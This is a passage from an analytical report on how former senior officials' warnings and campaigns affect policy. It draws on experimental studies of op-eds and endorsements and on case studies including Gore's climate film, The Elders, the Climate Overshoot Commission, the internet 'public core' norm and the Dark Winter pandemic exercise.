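Goldfien adds that a hawk's credibility with voters matters less where voters can't remove the leader. In the two cases he examines, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, an elected hawk dealt with an unelected dove. Ronald Reagan and Menachem Begin needed their reputations to win support at home, while Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat could act on their own preferences, and their eagerness made them attractive partners. Both cases ended in agreement, so they don't show how often such pairings fail. But they suggest that former officials'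 public campaigns matter most in democracies, and that former officials trying to influence an authoritarian government would do better to look for a sympathetic leader or adviser, as the Palme Commission found in Georgi Arbatov.

### Newspaper articles

The four made their case in newspaper articles, and there is good evidence that such articles change readers' minds. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five published op-eds or none, then asked everyone about the policies involved. The articles argued for libertarian positions on the Amtrak railway, climate change, a flat income tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Ekins and Kirby worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research centre that paid the respondents and whose scholars had written four of the five articles.

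The researchers ran the experiment twice. According to the *Errata* on Coppock's website, 3,571 people took part through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 2,181 took part in a separate elite sample that included journalists, congressional staff, academics and people who worked in finance. The elite sample read four of the articles, but not the one on climate. The researchers had emailed more than 32,000 such people. About 7 per cent responded, and they may have been unusually open to reading arguments.

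The average article moved opinion on its subject by 0.52 standard deviations among the public and 0.28 among the elites. Reading an article moved about an additional 20% of the public and 12% of the elites past the midpoint of opinion among people who had read nothing. Democrats also moved in the intended direction, though less than Republicans did. About half of the effect on the public had disappeared after ten days, but it declined little more by day 30. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an article temporarily makes certain considerations easier to recall and also gives readers information that they keep.

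These results don't show whether a famous author persuades people better than an obscure one, because every article kept its real byline and the author's real position, and the researchers never showed the same text under different names. The only well-known politician among the authors, Senator Rand Paul, wrote the article on the flat tax. It moved the elites by only 0.10 standard deviations on a scale that combined several questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Thaya Knight, a far less famous author, wrote the article on Wall Street, which moved both groups more than any other. The articles' subjects were too different for a conclusive comparison, but the results suggest that an article can persuade readers without a famous author.

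In one of the op-eds, Richard Lindzen argued that politicians were bullying scientists who challenged alarm about the climate. Members of the public who read it became less inclined to call climate change a crisis. People who play down a danger can therefore use op-eds to persuade, just as those who warn about it can.

The experiment also doesn't test whether an article gets published and read, which is probably where fame matters most. The respondents had agreed to read what the researchers gave them, and the public sample spent two to four minutes on each article. Outside the experiment, readers skip articles whose authors don't interest them, and editors reject most of what they receive. A former secretary of state may persuade readers no better than a good policy analyst would with the same article, but is much more likely to get it into *The Wall Street Journal* and onto a senator's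 desk.

Coppock and colleagues estimate that even the most successful op-eds reach about 0.2 per cent of American adults. If a tenth of those readers changed their minds, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points. They also cite a field experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues, who sent households in Virginia free copies of *The Washington Post* or *The Washington Times*. The newspapers had little effect on opinions about political events, though recipients of either one became more likely to support the Democratic candidate for governor. An article by former officials therefore can't do much through mass opinion alone, and any effect it has comes mostly through the few readers who make policy or write about it.

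### Endorsements and party

Retired American generals and admirals endorse candidates at every presidential election, so researchers have studied them more than they have studied former ministers. In the summer of 2012, Golby, Dropp and Feaver asked 2,517 registered voters whom they would choose for president (*Military Campaigns*, 2012). About a third had just read that most members of the military and veterans supported Barack Obama, another third had read the same about Mitt Romney, and the rest had read neither.

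Reading that the military backed Obama or Romney did not change either candidate's overall support by a statistically significant amount. Among independents, Obama's support was 41 per cent in the group that read he had military backing and 32 per cent in the group that read nothing. Romney's support was 43 per cent with the message that the military backed him and 42 per cent without it. Golby, Dropp and Feaver suggest that voters think of soldiers as conservative, so military support surprised them only when it went to a Democrat.

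This fits the theory of speaking against type, but the evidence is weak. Obama's gain shrank to 4 points and was no longer significant when independents who leaned towards one candidate were included. Among voters who refused to choose a party even when pressed, Obama gained 12 points and Romney gained 10. Neither gain was significant, and the expected endorsement seems to have worked nearly as well as the surprising one. These voters made up about 12 per cent of the sample, or roughly a hundred people in each group, which is too few to detect small differences. The messages did not mention any retired officer by name or rank, so the experiment tested the reputation of the armed forces more than that of any messenger.

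Military opinion has a clearer effect on questions about war. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) drew on nearly 12,000 interviews in which some people first learned what senior military leaders thought about a proposed intervention abroad. Public opposition rose when the leaders opposed the intervention, and support rose by a smaller amount when they favoured it. This may be because people expect generals to favour military action and so learn more from their doubts, or because people take criticism more seriously than praise.

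The officers' views mainly changed whether people thought an intervention was legitimate, and had less effect on whether they expected it to succeed. This is surprising, since a general's expertise is mostly in judging whether an operation will work. It suggests that respondents treated the officers as a guide to what decent or sensible people thought, and not just as a source of technical information. A former president who knows little about virology or machine learning could persuade people in the same way, which would help a campaign, but listeners would learn nothing about the danger itself.

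Messengers can lose credibility by taking sides in elections. In a 2018 experiment by Michael Robinson, reported by Good Authority, people thought less of retired officers who endorsed or spoke up for partisan candidates. They judged endorsers from the other political side to be less trustworthy and less qualified.

Messengers can also be more persuasive when they speak against their party's position. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change*, gave Americans accurate information about the scientific consensus on global warming, attributed to different partisan sources. People were most likely to accept it when it came from Republicans, whose party had an interest in denying it. This is the experiment closest to a former official's warning about a neglected risk. However, it measured agreement about what scientists believe, and someone can accept the science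 and still oppose a carbon tax.

How much a party label matters depends on the issue. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, found that on some international questions almost any expert could move opinion, including experts from the opposing party. On others, only messages attributed to a party had an effect. A danger on which the parties haven't yet taken sides would probably fall into the first group. If so, former officials of any party can be useful early on, but once the subject becomes partisan, a campaign needs someone from the reluctant party.

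The theory is hard to apply to AI because most former officials have no type to speak against. Few people know what view of machine learning to expect from a retired foreign minister. A warning from a former official known for opposing regulation, or for wanting to outcompete China at any cost, would be more informative. The people who build the technology speak against their commercial interest when they warn about it, like the heads of arms companies in Støre's comparison. But some listeners suspect that executives exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. In terms of the Bayes example, those listeners think false alarms are common, so they learn little from the warning.

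Surveys provide more evidence about trust in institutions than about trust in particular messengers. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults published in April 2025, about six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. People might place more trust in a messenger who belongs to neither group. A former minister might fill that role, or might remind people of the government they already distrust.

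### Persuading the people who decide

Survey experiments mostly measure the opinions of people who have no direct say over policy. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, a Pew poll found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. The outcome depended on a few undecided senators. Kreps and colleagues use a game-theoretic model and four treaties to explain how a president wins over such senators.

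The model by Kreps and colleagues has a president, a senator whose vote decides whether an arms treaty passes, and a second senator who specialises in defence. The president and the specialist know whether the other country can be trusted, but the deciding senator doesn't. A very dovish president would want to cut weapons even if the other side cheated, so the deciding senator learns little from the president's signature. A campaigner who warns about everything has the same problem. The specialist would never support an unsafe treaty, so the deciding senator can rely on the specialist's endorsement. A specialist who is more hawkish than the deciding senator can demand something in return, usually more defence spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

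Kreps and colleagues argue that an endorsement can be informative even when the president has paid for it, because the specialist would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one. The other senators can see what the president paid and infer from the price that the treaty is safe. In the Bayes example, payment nearly destroyed the former hawk's credibility because it bought his warnings about trivial dangers too. A payment therefore ruins an endorsement when it would have secured it whether or not it was deserved. The argument is sound, but it assumes that senators know roughly what the specialist would have charged to endorse a bad treaty, which is a lot to expect in practice.

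The cases fit the model fairly well. In 1972 Nixon's agreements limiting long-range missiles and missile defences each passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. He promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff new submarines and bombers, but he wanted to build those anyway. When Jimmy Carter signed a second agreement on long-range weapons in 1979, he needed a hawk to vouch for it and turned to Sam Nunn, a senator respected on defence. Senator Lawton Chiles explained that colleagues without time to master the subject "look around for somebody you can trust".

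Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3 per cent. In December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent, which did not fully satisfy Nunn. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the SALT II treaty from consideration. The Senate approved George W. Bush's arms treaty with Russia by 95 votes to 0 in 2003. Obama, like Carter, came under pressure to spend more on defence, and he had to promise money for modernising nuclear weapons to get New START through.

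Four treaties are a small sample, and relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 and 2010 than when the two Republican presidents sought approval. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish distrust of a dove from a wish to deny the other party a victory. Still, the cases suggest that a president may be willing to spend billions of dollars to win an informed hawk's endorsement. They also matter for understanding Nunn in 2007, because he had known for almost thirty years what his approval was worth.

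A retired official, without a specialist senator's vote or up-to-date briefings, is in a weaker position than Nunn was in 1979. Obama's aides still looked for prominent supporters outside the Senate, and Kreps and colleagues think the most valuable were Republicans such as James Baker and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. Former officials can vouch for a treaty that resembles ones they negotiated, but a senator learns much less from their endorsement when the issue is a newer technology.

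Researchers disagree about how far results from the public apply to officials. Joshua Kertzer, whose work Mattes and Weeks cite in support of their own, found that elites and ordinary people respond to experiments in much the same way. The elites in the op-ed study moved in the same direction as the public, but only about half as far. Mattes and Weeks also concede that officials with detailed intelligence about a foreign leader may rely less on reputation. Serving ministers face pressures that surveys don't reproduce, such as a hostile finance ministry or an ally who objects. Even respondents who really change their minds may never vote on the issue or write to a legislator about it.

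The experiments described here used imaginary presidents, unnamed officers or authors whose names never varied. None compared a real former president or minister with another messenger delivering the same warning. Al Gore's film about climate change is a partial exception, because researchers have measured its effect on real behaviour.

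## Climate change, solar geoengineering and cyberspace, 2006–2026

Al Gore had been out of office for more than five years when *An Inconvenient Truth* opened across the United States on 2 June 2006. The documentary shows the former vice president giving his slide lecture on global warming. It grossed about $20 million in its first two months and won an Academy Award. Gore shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

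George Shultz and his colleagues had written about nuclear weapons mainly for people who make policy or comment on it, but Gore wanted to persuade the public. He spends most of his film arguing that climate change is happening and describing its consequences. The film gives specific advice only during the closing credits, mostly about things a household can do, such as driving less or changing a light bulb.

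### Cinemas and carbon offsets

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, tested whether *An Inconvenient Truth* changed people's behaviour. He looked at voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to projects such as tree planting meant to make up for the buyer's own emissions. Concern about the climate is one of the main reasons to buy an offset, so a film might visibly affect sales. The change in electricity use would be too small to detect. If 2 per cent of a neighbourhood saw the film and each viewer cut consumption by a tenth, the total would fall by only 0.2 per cent.

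The film's distributor gave Jacobsen a list of the 1,389 American zip codes with a cinema that had shown it. Carbonfund, a non-profit seller of offsets, gave him records of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008. He counted a zip code as close if it was within ten miles of one on the distributor's list. People in close areas already bought more offsets than people further away, so he measured whether the gap widened in June and July 2006, when the film did 82 per cent of its American business. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the film, as they did before it opened and after it left cinemas.

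Offset purchases in the close areas rose by about 50 per cent relative to the others. Jacobsen's main estimates ranged from 45 to 63 per cent, and the figure was still about 40 per cent after he allowed for demographic differences and diverging trends. The effect was largest within five miles of a showing and shrank with distance out to about fifteen miles, as one would expect if the film caused the increase.

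There were weak signs of the effect in August and September, but by October it was close to zero. Carbonfund's offsets usually covered a year, so buyers who were still convinced would have been due to renew in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no second rise. Carbonfund sent no anniversary reminders, which may be part of the reason. Purchases didn't dip below normal in the autumn of 2006, so the film seems to have produced extra purchases and not just earlier ones.

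Jacobsen attributes only 182 additional offsets, worth $16,150, to the film. If every other seller's sales rose in the same proportion, the national effect was about 117,000 tons of carbon dioxide, roughly what 5,500 of the more than 100 million American households emit in a year.

The film could therefore have affected the climate only by changing opinion or behaviour more widely. Jacobsen thinks it may partly explain why the share of Americans who told Pew that human activity was warming the Earth rose from 41 per cent in June 2006 to 50 per cent in July. But at an average ticket price of about $6.50, the film sold some three million tickets in those two months, and nine percentage points is about 20 million adults. Even if it persuaded everyone who saw it, most of the change must have come from news coverage, conversation or something unrelated to Gore.

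Other research also found that the film changed attitudes more than behaviour. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, summarises surveys of cinema-goers and students which found that the film increased knowledge of the causes of warming and willingness to cut emissions. A follow-up survey a month later found little change in what people did.

None of these studies shows how much Gore's fame contributed, because there was no version of the lecture by an unknown scientist to compare with his. His fame probably mattered most for distribution, since few slide lectures reach more than a thousand cinemas. The British government also sent the film to secondary schools in England. In October 2007 a High Court judge ruled that schools could show it only with guidance for teachers, partly because it promoted a partisan political view.

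### Gore and the party divide

American critics, including some who wanted action on climate, made a similar complaint. They thought the prominence of Gore, the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, had made climate change look like a Democratic cause and put Republicans off.

Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s, and Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that signals from leading Democrats caused the backlash. They compared which politicians appeared in climate news with the results of nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research centre that often criticises mainstream environmentalism, similarly argues that conservative news outlets were less uniformly hostile to climate science than people assume, but that conservatives heard appeals for action overwhelmingly from politicians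 they opposed.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, supports part of this argument. He found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, but made no difference to whether they doubted evolution. A general distrust of science would not produce that pattern, which suggests that conservatives learned their doubts about climate change from politics.

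But Republican voters could have learned these views either because Democrats repelled them or because their own leaders taught them to doubt. If Democrats repelled them, Gore's campaign did harm and he would have done better to stay in the background. If Republican leaders were responsible, his silence would have made little difference. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) stresses the second explanation, in which voters follow signals from their preferred party and media with little regard for accuracy. Tesler's results fit either explanation, and Merkley and Stecula's evidence concerns Democratic politicians in general rather than Gore alone.

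The timing also counts against blaming the film. Republican scepticism was already growing in the 1990s, when Gore was vice president. Two years after the film opened, the Republicans nominated John McCain, who supported a legal cap on emissions. Gore evidently saw the danger, because in 2008 his campaign group paid for a television advertisement in which Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, and called for action. Gingrich later said he regretted it. The House passed a cap on emissions by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it.

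Jacobsen also found that the film's effect on offset purchases was, if anything, larger in conservative places, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about how Republicans responded, since the buyers in conservative zip codes may have been Democrats.

Gore probably deepened an existing divide. He drew attention to the subject (level 1 on the scale used here), but a less partisan figure might have done so without dividing people as much. In the experiment on messengers described earlier, Americans were most likely to accept the scientific consensus when they heard it from Republicans, so Republican elder statesmen were an obvious alternative.

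### The Baker–Shultz carbon dividend

In February 2017 James Baker and George Shultz, Republicans who had each been both treasury secretary and secretary of state, published "The Conservative Case for Carbon Dividends" with Henry Paulson, another former treasury secretary, and several economists and businessmen. They published it through a new organisation, the Climate Leadership Council. Shultz was 96 and had already spent ten years campaigning on nuclear weapons.

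The plan had four parts. The government would tax carbon dioxide at $40 a ton, with the rate rising over time, and collect the tax where fossil fuels enter the economy, such as mines and ports. It would return all the money to the public in equal shares, about $2,000 a year for a family of four by the group's estimate. Importers would pay a border charge on goods from countries without a similar tax. In exchange, Congress would repeal regulations that the tax made unnecessary, including President Obama's limits on power stations, and protect companies from lawsuits over past emissions.

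Families still have an incentive to pollute less when the tax revenue is returned to them. A family's dividend is the same however much fuel it burns, so it saves the full tax on each ton of emissions it avoids. Families that use less fossil fuel than average receive more in dividends than they pay in tax.

Baker and others presented the plan at the White House to Gary Cohn, President Trump's chief economic adviser, on the day they published it. In June Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. In July 2018 the House passed a resolution calling a carbon tax harmful to the economy, by 229 votes to 180, with only six Republicans against. More than 3,500 economists, including 27 Nobel laureates and every living former chair of the Federal Reserve, eventually signed a statement in favour of a carbon tax with dividends, but Congress never voted on the plan.

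Congress had several reasons to ignore Baker and Shultz's carbon tax plan. Most Republican members had signed a pledge not to raise taxes, and many came from states that produce coal or oil. Baker and Shultz had served Reagan and the elder Bush, and had little influence over a party that Trump now led. Democrats were more open to the tax but did not want to give up regulation and lawsuits, and the Climate Leadership Council dropped the plan's protection from lawsuits in 2019. Support from ExxonMobil and other oil companies also made some Democrats suspicious of the plan. When Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022, they used subsidies and needed no Republican votes.

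A warning from an unlikely advocate works by convincing listeners that a danger is real, but some Republicans in Congress already accepted that climate change was dangerous. They objected to the cost of the tax, which did not depend on who proposed it. The four had faced an easier task on nuclear weapons, because a president can adopt the goal of abolition in a speech.

### The Elders

The Elders, unlike Gore or the Republicans Baker and Shultz, were supposed to be a group that belonged to no country or party. The entrepreneur Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel suggested to Nelson Mandela that the world needed something like the elders of a village. Mandela announced the group in Johannesburg on 18 July 2007, his 89th birthday, with Archbishop Desmond Tutu as its first chair. The early members included the former US president Jimmy Carter, the former Irish president Mary Robinson,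 the former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan and the former Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland. Some members had never held high political office, including the Bangladeshi banker Muhammad Yunus and the Indian labour organiser Ela Bhatt.

Members may not hold public office, and they speak for no government. Private donors pay for a staff in London. Annan succeeded Tutu as chair in 2013, followed by Robinson and then the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos. Later members have included Ban Ki-moon, another former UN secretary-general, and Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico.

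The full group usually meets twice a year to agree on its priorities. In its first years it concentrated on conflicts and human rights. From 2023 it focused more on dangers to humanity as a whole, at first climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and later also AI.

Their most distinctive method is the private visit. Two to four members travel to meet a head of government, and often opposition figures or victims of a conflict, then decide how much to make public. Visits depend on the host's consent. In November 2008 Zimbabwe refused to admit Annan, Carter and Mandela's wife, Graça Machel, who wanted to look into its humanitarian crisis. Four members visited Pyongyang in April 2011. Kim Jong-il did not receive them but sent a message offering to meet South Korea's president. No meeting followed. The group also publishes statements and open letters and speaks at summits.

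The Elders' method suits conflicts better than climate change. A former president can carry messages between two enemies who won't talk to each other. The nearly 200 governments at the annual UN climate conferences (COPs) already talk to each other constantly and have their own experts. The main obstacles are cost and domestic politics, and The Elders can do little about either.

The group's best-known intervention on climate came just before the 2023 conference in Dubai. In an online discussion on 21 November, Robinson pressed the conference's president, Sultan Al Jaber, who also ran Abu Dhabi's state oil company, to commit to phasing out fossil fuels. He replied that no science showed a phase-out was necessary to keep warming to 1.5°C. *The Guardian* published the exchange on 3 December, during the conference, and he had to defend his respect for science to the press. Ten days later governments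 agreed for the first time to call for a transition away from fossil fuels.

Robinson asked her question before the agreement, so it could have influenced the outcome, and the embarrassment may have made it harder for Al Jaber to preside over a weak text. But more than a hundred countries were already demanding a phase-out, and the United States and China had reached an understanding on energy shortly before the conference. The agreement would probably have looked much the same without her.

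In October 2026, a month before the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Brundtland (2026) published *The climate crisis will not wait for the world’s geopolitics to improve*, asking leaders to bring commitments equal to the scale of the crisis. She called for a faster transition to clean energy and more climate finance, and asked Turkey and Australia, which jointly led the conference, to unite countries behind a credible plan. She praised France and Germany for publishing timetables for giving up coal, oil and gas, and welcomed two new coalitions, one for phasing out fossil fuels and one for expanding electrification.

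Governments had begun all of these efforts before she wrote, so her letter encouraged work already under way. It gave no figure, date or wording that a delegate could have put into a draft. She may not have needed to, since specialists at the conference could supply those, but a letter of this kind is unlikely to go beyond level 1.

Brundtland had more influence while she was in office. The UN commission she chaired published *Our Common Future* in 1987, when she was prime minister. The report made "sustainable development" a standard term of diplomacy, and governments adopted the term at the Rio summit five years later. Andrew Cooper's remark that The Elders have had no defining moment also applies to their climate work.

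### A moratorium on dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. It would act quickly and might cost little enough for one large country to try alone. But it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air and could change rainfall in other countries, and temperatures would rebound if it stopped suddenly. Few international rules cover who may do it.

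The Climate Overshoot Commission began work on this gap in 2022. "Overshoot" refers to warming beyond the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the commission, and six of the other eleven members had also held high office. They included former presidents of Niger and Kiribati, former Canadian prime minister Kim Campbell, and former foreign ministers of Spain and Pakistan. The commission met six times and had three scientific advisers and a group of six young people.

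The Climate Overshoot Commission's *Reducing the Risks of Climate Overshoot* (2023) mostly recommends familiar policies. It calls on governments to phase out fossil fuels, with the richest countries moving fastest, and to spend more on adapting to a warmer climate and removing carbon dioxide from the air. On solar geoengineering, it recommends more research, along with a moratorium on deployment and on any outdoor experiment large enough to risk significant harm across a border, whoever conducts it and for whatever purpose.

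Research would expand, but outdoor experiments could take place only in countries with effective environmental regulation, and scientists would have to publish their data and methods. Profit-making companies could not lead the research, and fossil fuel interests could not fund it. An independent scientific panel would review the evidence every few years.

News organisations took opposite messages from this. Climate Home News ran the headline *Overshoot Commission calls for research into solar geoengineering*, while Dawn ran *Climate panel backs moratorium on tech to dim Sun* (2023). Opponents of the technology saw the combination of research and a moratorium as a trick. The research institute Climate Analytics, in *Overshoot Commission’s veneer of neutrality is solar radiation modification PR by stealth* (2023), asked whether the report was a "trojan horse" for testing. Campaigners for the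 Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, in their *Response to Overshoot Commission Report*, pointed out that private funders had paid for the commission.

The two sides disagree about the effects of research. The commission thinks governments know too little and could end up deciding in ignorance. Opponents fear that research creates experts, companies and expectations that make deployment more likely, and gives governments an excuse to delay cutting emissions. The moratorium doesn't settle the disagreement, because it permits small outdoor experiments, and the commission's summary gives no numerical threshold for "significant" harm.

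Governments have not adopted the commission's package. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual diplomatic gathering in France that hosted the commission, submitted the moratorium as a contribution to the UN's Pact for the Future. The pact world leaders adopted in September 2024 does not include it. Earlier that year, Switzerland had asked the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering. It withdrew the proposal because governments could not agree, and African countries wanted a stronger position against any use.

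Some official positions resemble the commission's but have other origins. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked countries to avoid large-scale geoengineering until science and regulation improved. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, eight months before the commission reported, after an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur there. In December 2024 the European Union's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment, along with carefully regulated research. This resembles Lamy's proposal, and the advisers could have read his report, but EU officials had announced their interest in the subject before he published it.

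Research has expanded, though not entirely as the commission advised. In May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. That October Stardust, a company that wants to sell the technology to governments, raised $60 million from investors. The commission had opposed this kind of profit-led research. It reached level 1 because it drew attention to the subject, but the clearest parts of its advice have had no traceable effect on law.

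### The public core of the internet

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace had a narrower idea and got further with it. It began work in February 2017. It had 28 members, according to one of them, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, in CircleID's *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019). The first chair was Marina Kaljurand, a former Estonian foreign minister. Michael Chertoff, a former American secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former Indian deputy national security adviser, led it when it reported in November 2019. Other members came from industry, universities and the organisations that run the internet. Martha Finnemore, co-author of the theory of how norms spread, advised it.

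The commission wanted to protect what it called the public core of the internet, the shared systems that every user depends on. These include the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that identify computers, and the protocols that route traffic between networks. An attack on them could cut off people in countries uninvolved in the dispute.

The idea came from the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders, whose *The Public Core of the Internet* (2015) proposed that governments treat these protocols and infrastructure as off limits to unwarranted interference. The commission credits him as an early proponent. In Kingdon's terms, Broeders had a solution ready, and the commissioners supplied the connections and wording that governments could copy. In November 2017 they called on states and everyone else not to do anything that "intentionally and substantially damages the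 general availability or integrity" of this core, and not to knowingly let others do so.

Each qualification in that sentence makes it easier for a government to sign. "Intentionally" exempts accidents, "substantially" exempts minor interference, and "general" leaves room for an operation against a single target. *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), the final report of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, explains that a norm that is too precise is hard to agree on and may have gaps, while one that is too vague leaves unclear what it forbids.

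The final report proposed eight norms in all, including ones that would protect election systems, forbid tampering with products before they reach customers, and stop companies from launching their own attacks on hackers. The commission included the last of these in response to proposals to let victims "hack back", which it thought dangerous because attackers often route their traffic through innocent organisations such as hospitals.

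In November 2018 President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a voluntary declaration that repeats the sentence about the public core almost word for word. More than fifty governments supported it at the start and the United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China did not join.

Protection of the internet's public core then entered binding law through the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), which gave a permanent mandate to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. As the commission noted in *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet* (2019), under Article 5 the agency must help governments develop policies for "sustaining the general availability or integrity of the public core of the open internet". The act's preamble names the systems to protect. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law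 to replace the act, and its preamble keeps the passage and adds the resilience of the public core to its aims.

This is level 2, but the law is weaker than the norm. The commission wanted to stop states from attacking the public core, while the act gives an EU agency the job of helping to defend it but doesn't prohibit anyone from attacking it.

The UN texts come closer to a prohibition. In 2015 governments agreed on eleven voluntary norms, one of which is that states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure. The commission objected that it was unclear whether this covered the internet's core, since most people think of critical infrastructure as power, banking or telephones. In 2021 a UN group of experts from 25 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, listed "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet"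 as a possible example of critical infrastructure. It also listed electoral processes, another of the commission's concerns.

A separate UN working group, open to every member state, also said in 2021 that countries should try to ensure the internet's general availability and integrity (the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces the passage). Its successor adopted the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), which calls malicious activity that affects the internet's availability or integrity a "real and growing concern" and mentions undersea cables as a weak point. Discussion now continues in a permanent UN body, which held its organisational session in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

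The UN texts drop the phrase "public core", and each government still decides what counts as critical within its own borders. The norms are still voluntary and still number eleven. They address only states, whereas the commission also wanted to bind companies and other private actors.

The repeated wording is good evidence that the proposal reached the people who drafted these texts, but weaker evidence that the former officials were responsible. The Dutch government was interested in Broeders's idea before the commission existed, and it supported the commission and promoted the idea at the UN. *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference* (2021), a study of the two UN groups while they were still negotiating, notes that many governments and private organisations had asked them to consider the public core. Dutch support would probably have brought some version of the idea to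 the EU and the UN even without the former officials, though perhaps later and in different words.

Marietje Schaake may have been the commission's most useful member for the EU law, because she was still serving in the European Parliament when it debated and passed the act. Georgi Arbatov had played a similar part in the Palme Commission, as a serving insider who could take its ideas home.

### Broad appeals and draftable rules

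Gore and The Elders made broad moral appeals that reached millions of people, but the traceable effects stop at level 1. Very few people have heard of the public core of the internet, yet European law includes a clause about it, and the major powers have accepted UN texts that contain a version of that clause. A narrow rule that officials can copy into a draft therefore seems more likely to reach level 2.

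The carbon dividend and the solar geoengineering moratorium were also specific enough to draft, but neither became law. Cost was part of the reason. A tax of $40 a ton would have raised about $200 billion a year, and many people would have noticed it. The clause on the public core only gave an existing agency one more task, and almost no government wants to defend breaking the internet for everyone. The moratorium would have required almost nothing of governments in 2023, since none was deploying the technology, but it satisfied neither those who wanted a permanent ban nor those who wanted to keep the option open.

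The commission on cyberspace was also lucky with its timing. EU officials had proposed the Cybersecurity Act two months before the commission issued its call, so there was already a bill to amend, and the UN groups had reports to write. Baker and Shultz had no bill moving through Congress, and the president opposed them.

Adopting a rule that requires little of states may not reduce the danger much. Nobody has shown that any state has called off an attack because of the norm on the public core. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace warned that norms without consequences for violators become "little more than words on paper". It wanted a standing body in which governments, companies and civil society would deal with such problems together. The commission's secretariat closed after publishing a last series of papers in December 2021, according to *Global Commission on the Stability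 of Cyberspace (GCSC)*, a page by HCSS, the Dutch research centre that helped to run the commission.

Narrow rules also look better in this comparison because their influence is easier to see. When a law repeats an unusual phrase, anyone can trace the phrase to the people who wrote it. But there would be no record if a delegate in Dubai argued harder for a fossil fuel phase-out because of Robinson's exchange with Al Jaber, or if a senator voted for clean energy because of something he remembered from Gore's film.

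## Pandemic warnings before and after COVID-19, 2001–2026

For almost twenty years before 2020, former officials warned governments that they were not ready for a major outbreak, and COVID-19 proved the warnings right. Most of the warnings described so far cannot yet be checked in this way, because no nuclear war or attack on the internet's core has happened. After the pandemic began, two former heads of government led the main international inquiry into what had gone wrong. Comparing the periods before and after COVID-19 shows how much a disaster changes what former officials can achieve.

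### Dark Winter, 2001

On 22 and 23 June 2001 Sam Nunn, who had left the Senate four years earlier, played the US president in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, organised it with the Johns Hopkins biodefence centre and two other bodies. Most of the other players had also held senior posts, including James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who played the CIA director. The sociologist Andrew Lakoff writes in *Unprepared* that the organisers wanted people who knew how officials would react and whose accounts of the exercise serving officials would believe.

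In the scenario, terrorists release smallpox in shopping malls in three cities and infect 3,000 people, each of whom infects ten more. The players have 12 million doses of vaccine. Thirteen days after the first reports, there are 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine has run out, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). Frank Keating, the serving governor of Oklahoma, played himself and told Nunn that the governors would not let him turn their states into "leper colonies".

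The players could not have won the exercise. Lakoff writes that the designers studied 34 European outbreaks and based the rate of spread on one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. This is a reasonable way to train people, but it meant that officials could learn from the exercise what a severe outbreak would be like without learning how likely one was.

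Nunn told a House subcommittee on 23 July that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. The organisers also made a video for briefings. One committee chairman asked his staff how officials had got the outbreak under control, and they told him that nobody had. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, received the briefing. So did Tom Ridge, who was in charge of homeland security, and leading members of Congress.

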